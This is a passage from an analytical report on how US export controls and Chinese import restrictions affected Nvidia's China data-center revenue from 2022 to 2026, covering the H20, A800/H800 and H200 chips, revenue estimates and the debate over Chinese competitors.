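Converge Digest reported that the 2022 figure, about $400 million, was the amount of sales to China in Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that the new requirement might affect. Nvidia might not lose all of those sales, because customers might accept other products or the government might grant licenses.

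The 2025 figure is a cost resulting from the government's April 9, 2025 notice that the H20, until then a compliant chip, needed a license. Nvidia (2025) reported that the government added on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is one of the grounds for a notice under section 744.23(b).

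Nvidia now had a large stock of H20s and had promised to buy more parts for them. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss as soon as it can no longer sell goods for what they cost, and a similar rule applies to parts it has committed to buy. Nvidia estimated the total at up to about $5.5 billion, but the results it published on May 28 recorded a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Kress explained that the charge was lower because the company had been able to reuse some materials. Fortune (2025) reported that chief executive Jensen Huang described the rest as inventory that "cannot be sold or repurposed".

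The charge does not include lost sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began, and it reported that it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

Nvidia has not explained why it gave no figure in October 2023, but the circumstances differed from those in August 2022, when it had a published forecast to correct. Two days before the August 2022 notice, Nvidia (2022) had forecast revenue of $5.90 billion for the quarter, plus or minus 2 percent, or about $118 million. A loss of $400 million would have taken revenue well below that range. When the second notice arrived in October 2023, the current quarter had only six days left, and Nvidia did not publish a forecast for the next one until November 21.

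Nvidia also had much less reason to expect a charge like the one in 2025. With so many customers waiting, it could probably have sold its A800s and H800s elsewhere, perhaps at a discount, because they do AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100. The H20 is much slower, and by 2025 customers outside China could buy far better chips.

Nvidia presumably knew roughly how much its Chinese customers had ordered, and investors would probably have liked to know too. Item 8.01 does not require order figures, and a forecast of total results can be accurate without them. But Nvidia's shares rose about 1.5 percent on the day of the second filing. When the Journal published the $5 billion figure a week later, they fell by as much as 4.7 percent before recovering more than half of the loss, according to South China Morning Post's *US chip maker Nvidia’s shares drop after report of cancelled China orders*.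 Share prices move for many reasons, and Nvidia's had been drifting down since the middle of October, but investors seem to have learned something from the Journal that Nvidia had not told them.

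## Nvidia's China revenue after the rule

Nvidia forecast twice in October 2023 that the rule would have no meaningful near-term effect on its results. The quarter that ended on January 28, 2024 is the obvious test of those forecasts, because it was the first full quarter in which Nvidia needed a license to export the A800 and H800 to China.

### The first quarter under the rule

In November 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of $20.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter ending in January 2024, and it later reported $22.1 billion. Data Center revenue rose 27 percent from the previous quarter to a record $18.4 billion. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the increase to higher shipments of networking equipment and of Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. These results were consistent with Nvidia's October forecast that the rule would have no meaningful near-term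 effect on its financial results.

Nvidia's sales to China fell sharply after the rule. In November, Nvidia had disclosed that sales of the products that now needed a license, to China and the other affected destinations, had consistently made up about 20 to 25 percent of Data Center revenue. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said in February that China's share was a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the January quarter and that she expected a similar share in the following quarter (Fortune (2024)). Kress blamed the October rule for the decline.

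### Why the drop is not the cost of the rule

It is tempting to work out the rule's cost from these shares:

- 20 to 25 percent of $18.4 billion is $3.7 to $4.6 billion.
- 5 percent of $18.4 billion is $0.9 billion.
- The difference is $2.8 to $3.7 billion.

The two shares are hard to compare because they cover different sales. The 20 to 25 percent covers only products that now needed a license, sold to China and other destinations, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The mid-single-digit share is for China alone and includes every Data Center product sold there.

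According to Nvidia's annual report, China accounted for 14 percent of Data Center revenue in fiscal 2024, or about $6.7 billion of $47.5 billion. Subtracting $0.9 billion for the fourth quarter leaves about $5.7 billion for the first three, when Data Center revenue was $29.1 billion. China alone therefore made up about 20 percent of Data Center revenue before the rule, and its share then fell by roughly 75 percent.

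The bigger problem is that Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else. The calculation takes 20 to 25 percent of a total that already includes any chips Nvidia redirected from China to other customers. To estimate the cost, one has to ask what total revenue would have been without the rule. Suppose China would have kept a share *s* of Data Center revenue, and Nvidia resold a fraction *r* of the withheld chips elsewhere at the same price. Then, in billions of dollars,

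revenue without the rule = (18.4 − 0.92 × (1 − r)) ÷ (1 − s × (1 − r))

and the cost is that figure minus 18.4.

| Withheld chips resold elsewhere | Lost revenue if China's share had stayed at 20% | Lost revenue if it had stayed at 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Half | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 80% | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| All | $0 | $0 |

The simple subtraction is too low if Nvidia resold nothing and much too high if it resold nearly everything. The second case, near the bottom of the table, is probably closer to what happened. Nvidia wrote in November that it had additional demand from customers outside the affected countries, and in February, according to Fortune, chief executive Jensen Huang was still talking about having to "allocate" chips fairly among buyers. The H800 also uses the same die as the H100, so Nvidia could switch production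 to the H100.

However, the shortage protects Nvidia only until the company can make as many chips as its other customers want. After that, a lost Chinese order is a lost sale. Nobody knows whether China would have kept its 20 percent share, since American cloud companies were increasing their spending very quickly.

### Gaming cards, early orders and billing addresses

Nvidia also publishes total revenue by country. Its figure for China, which includes Hong Kong, fell from $4.0 billion in the October 2023 quarter to $1.9 billion in the January quarter. This total covers all products, not just AI chips. If Data Center sales to China were about $0.9 billion in the January quarter, roughly half of the China total came from other products, presumably mostly gaming cards.

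Early purchases may have made the drop look larger. Nvidia was reportedly trying to speed up deliveries to China until the October 23 notice, six days before the October quarter ended, and any shipments it moved forward would have raised that quarter's revenue and reduced the January quarter's. It is hard to tell how large this effect was. China revenue rose 47 percent from the July quarter to the October quarter, but worldwide Data Center revenue rose 41 percent, so the increase is weak evidence of a rush.

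Nvidia's country totals went by the customer's billing address, which need not be where the chips end up, and this is the hardest problem with the figures to fix. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys GPUs and sells them to a Chinese company in finished servers, the revenue can appear under Taiwan. In the best-known case, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore in fiscal 2025, 18 percent of its revenue, but said that shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent. It explained that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore and have the products sent elsewhere. That is a common business practice and not evidence of smuggling, but the figures do not show where the products were sent.

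Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites critics who trace as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. The article does not name the critics or explain their method, so the number deserves little weight. Some such demand does exist, though. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and that US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Computing power that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would not appear in Nvidia's China revenue, even if everyone involved obeyed the law.

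BIS did not restrict remote access to chips in 2023. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule, effective immediately, requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 to $62 billion next year. Kress said, much as Nvidia had in October 2023, that a backlog of other orders would protect total revenue.

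### The H20, 2024 to 2025

Sales to China recovered in fiscal 2025, mainly because of the H20, which still needed no license. Nvidia's total revenue from China, by billing address, grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of that year to $5.5 billion in the fourth. For the full year it was $17.1 billion, up 66 percent from $10.3 billion the year before. Nvidia's revenue grew faster elsewhere, so China's share of the total fell from 17 percent to 13 percent. In February 2025 Kress said that China's share of Data Center revenue remained well below its level before the export controls.

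Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the less than eleven weeks of the quarter that preceded the April 9, 2025 notice, which was about 12 percent of that quarter's Data Center revenue. Chinese companies may have been stocking up, since a restriction on the H20 had looked likely for months.

After the notice, Nvidia had trouble finding other buyers for the H20, a problem it had not expected with the A800 and H800. In the July 2025 quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. That let it reverse $180 million of its earlier $4.5 billion charge, a release listed in a footnote in Nvidia (2026). The argument that Nvidia can redirect its chips to other buyers is therefore much weaker for the H20.

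The government changed course that summer. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant H20 licenses, and by late August some Chinese customers had received them. Officials expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from these sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 to $5 billion of H20s in the October quarter. Sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of the earnings call by the AI software company VectorShift. Data Center revenue that quarter was $51.2 billion (Fortune (2025)), so the H20 contributed about 0.1 percent.

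### The H200, 2026

In late 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to match. The chips come from Taiwan but had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25 percent tariff before they went on to China. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

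The Chinese government then held up the imports. Officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips approved in total, and should prioritize Chinese processors for running models. This comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that cites earlier reporting by the Information. By comparison, the US government was willing to let each approved company buy up to 100,000, or a million in total if ten companies used their full allowance.

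In August 2026 Kress said that H200 shipments to Chinese customers had brought in less than 1 percent of Data Center revenue, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (*H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026). Data Center revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments brought in less than $890 million. Nvidia assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2 percent of its reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion. On the November 17 earnings call, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast.

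| Quarter ended | Data Center revenue | Reported sales | Share of Data Center revenue |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| January 28, 2024 | $18.4 billion | All Data Center products to China | Mid-single digits |
| April 27, 2025 | $39.1 billion | $4.6 billion of H20s | About 12% |
| October 26, 2025 | $51.2 billion | About $50 million of H20s | About 0.1% |
| July 26, 2026 | $89.0 billion | H200s to China | Below 1% |
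| October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China | About 2% |

The later rows cover only particular products, so they can leave out a lot of revenue. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These orders are not yet revenue, and the buyers may get a discount or cancel. But at list price they are worth more than fourteen times the licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter, and a figure for Hopper products would not include them.

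The same story reports that about 600,000 H200s are stored in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. The company reported less than $3.3 billion of these sales for the July and October quarters combined, which would be under $5,500 per stored chip, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or it had billed them elsewhere, or the unnamed sources were wrong about the number.

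### What kept sales down

US limits caused the drop in Nvidia's China sales at the end of 2023. Nvidia could no longer ship its main products to China without a license, and it had none. Its sales there fell at once, while demand elsewhere was booming. The limits also reduced sales in April 2025, when the notice prevented Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s in a single quarter.

US limits explain much less about Nvidia's China revenue from the late summer of 2025 on. Some customers had H20 licenses but bought very little. Kress said that sizable orders "never materialized" because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China" (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)). "Geopolitical issues" could refer to either government, but China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks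 in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

Local competition plausibly explains weak H20 sales, since the H20 is slow at arithmetic and Chinese chips did not have to be very good to compete with it. It is a poor explanation for weak H200 sales. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of the sources in AsiaOne. Buyers do not pay that much for a chip they can easily replace with a local one. The main obstacle in 2026 was the Chinese government, which limited imports that Chinese companies wanted. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes Beijing as loosening an import block while most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong.

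Nvidia's own choices also affected its China revenue. It raised its sales by designing the H20, and in November 2026 it stopped shipping the H200 even though US policy still allowed the shipments. Reuters reports that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The timing suggests politics played a part. Huang had resigned a week earlier after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and the remote-access rule was one day old. On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognized that national security was making "major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Technopolis News concludes that Nvidia would rather lose billions than keep testing Washington's patience. That may be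 right, but China was already refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may not have given up much.

### The dispute over Chinese competitors

Nvidia has argued for years that the controls help its Chinese rivals. On the May 2025 earnings call, Huang said that China will have AI in any case, and that the question is whose chips it will run on. The argument is that if Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other local companies and write their software for those chips. Those companies will then have the money and customers to improve, and will eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News), and Kress has warned that Nvidia needs access to China to stay competitive (Fortune).

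People who defend the controls reply that an H200 in a Chinese data center helps train Chinese models now, while the harm to American chipmakers is uncertain and years away. They add that Chinese chipmakers are limited more by manufacturing capacity than by demand, because separate US controls keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has probably passed that number since, but 200,000 is only a third of the number of H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China does not give it many more sales in the short run.

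Nvidia's results show little sign so far that losing China has weakened the company. Data Center revenue grew almost sixfold between the January 2024 and October 2026 quarters, and China contributed little of it by the end of that period. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the July 2026 quarter, 64 percent more than a year earlier. These figures do not refute Huang's argument, which is about the long term, because they would not reflect a Chinese competitor that becomes dangerous in 2030.

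The events of 2025 and 2026 are a better test of whether lifting the controls would keep China buying American chips. When the US government allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government restricted both chips itself. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

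China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, well before the 2022 controls, so the controls can at most have strengthened an existing policy. Nvidia could argue that they did, and it would probably be partly right, because no government wants to depend on a supplier that another government can cut off overnight. The Chinese government now protects its chipmakers' home market, and Washington cannot end that protection by approving more licenses.
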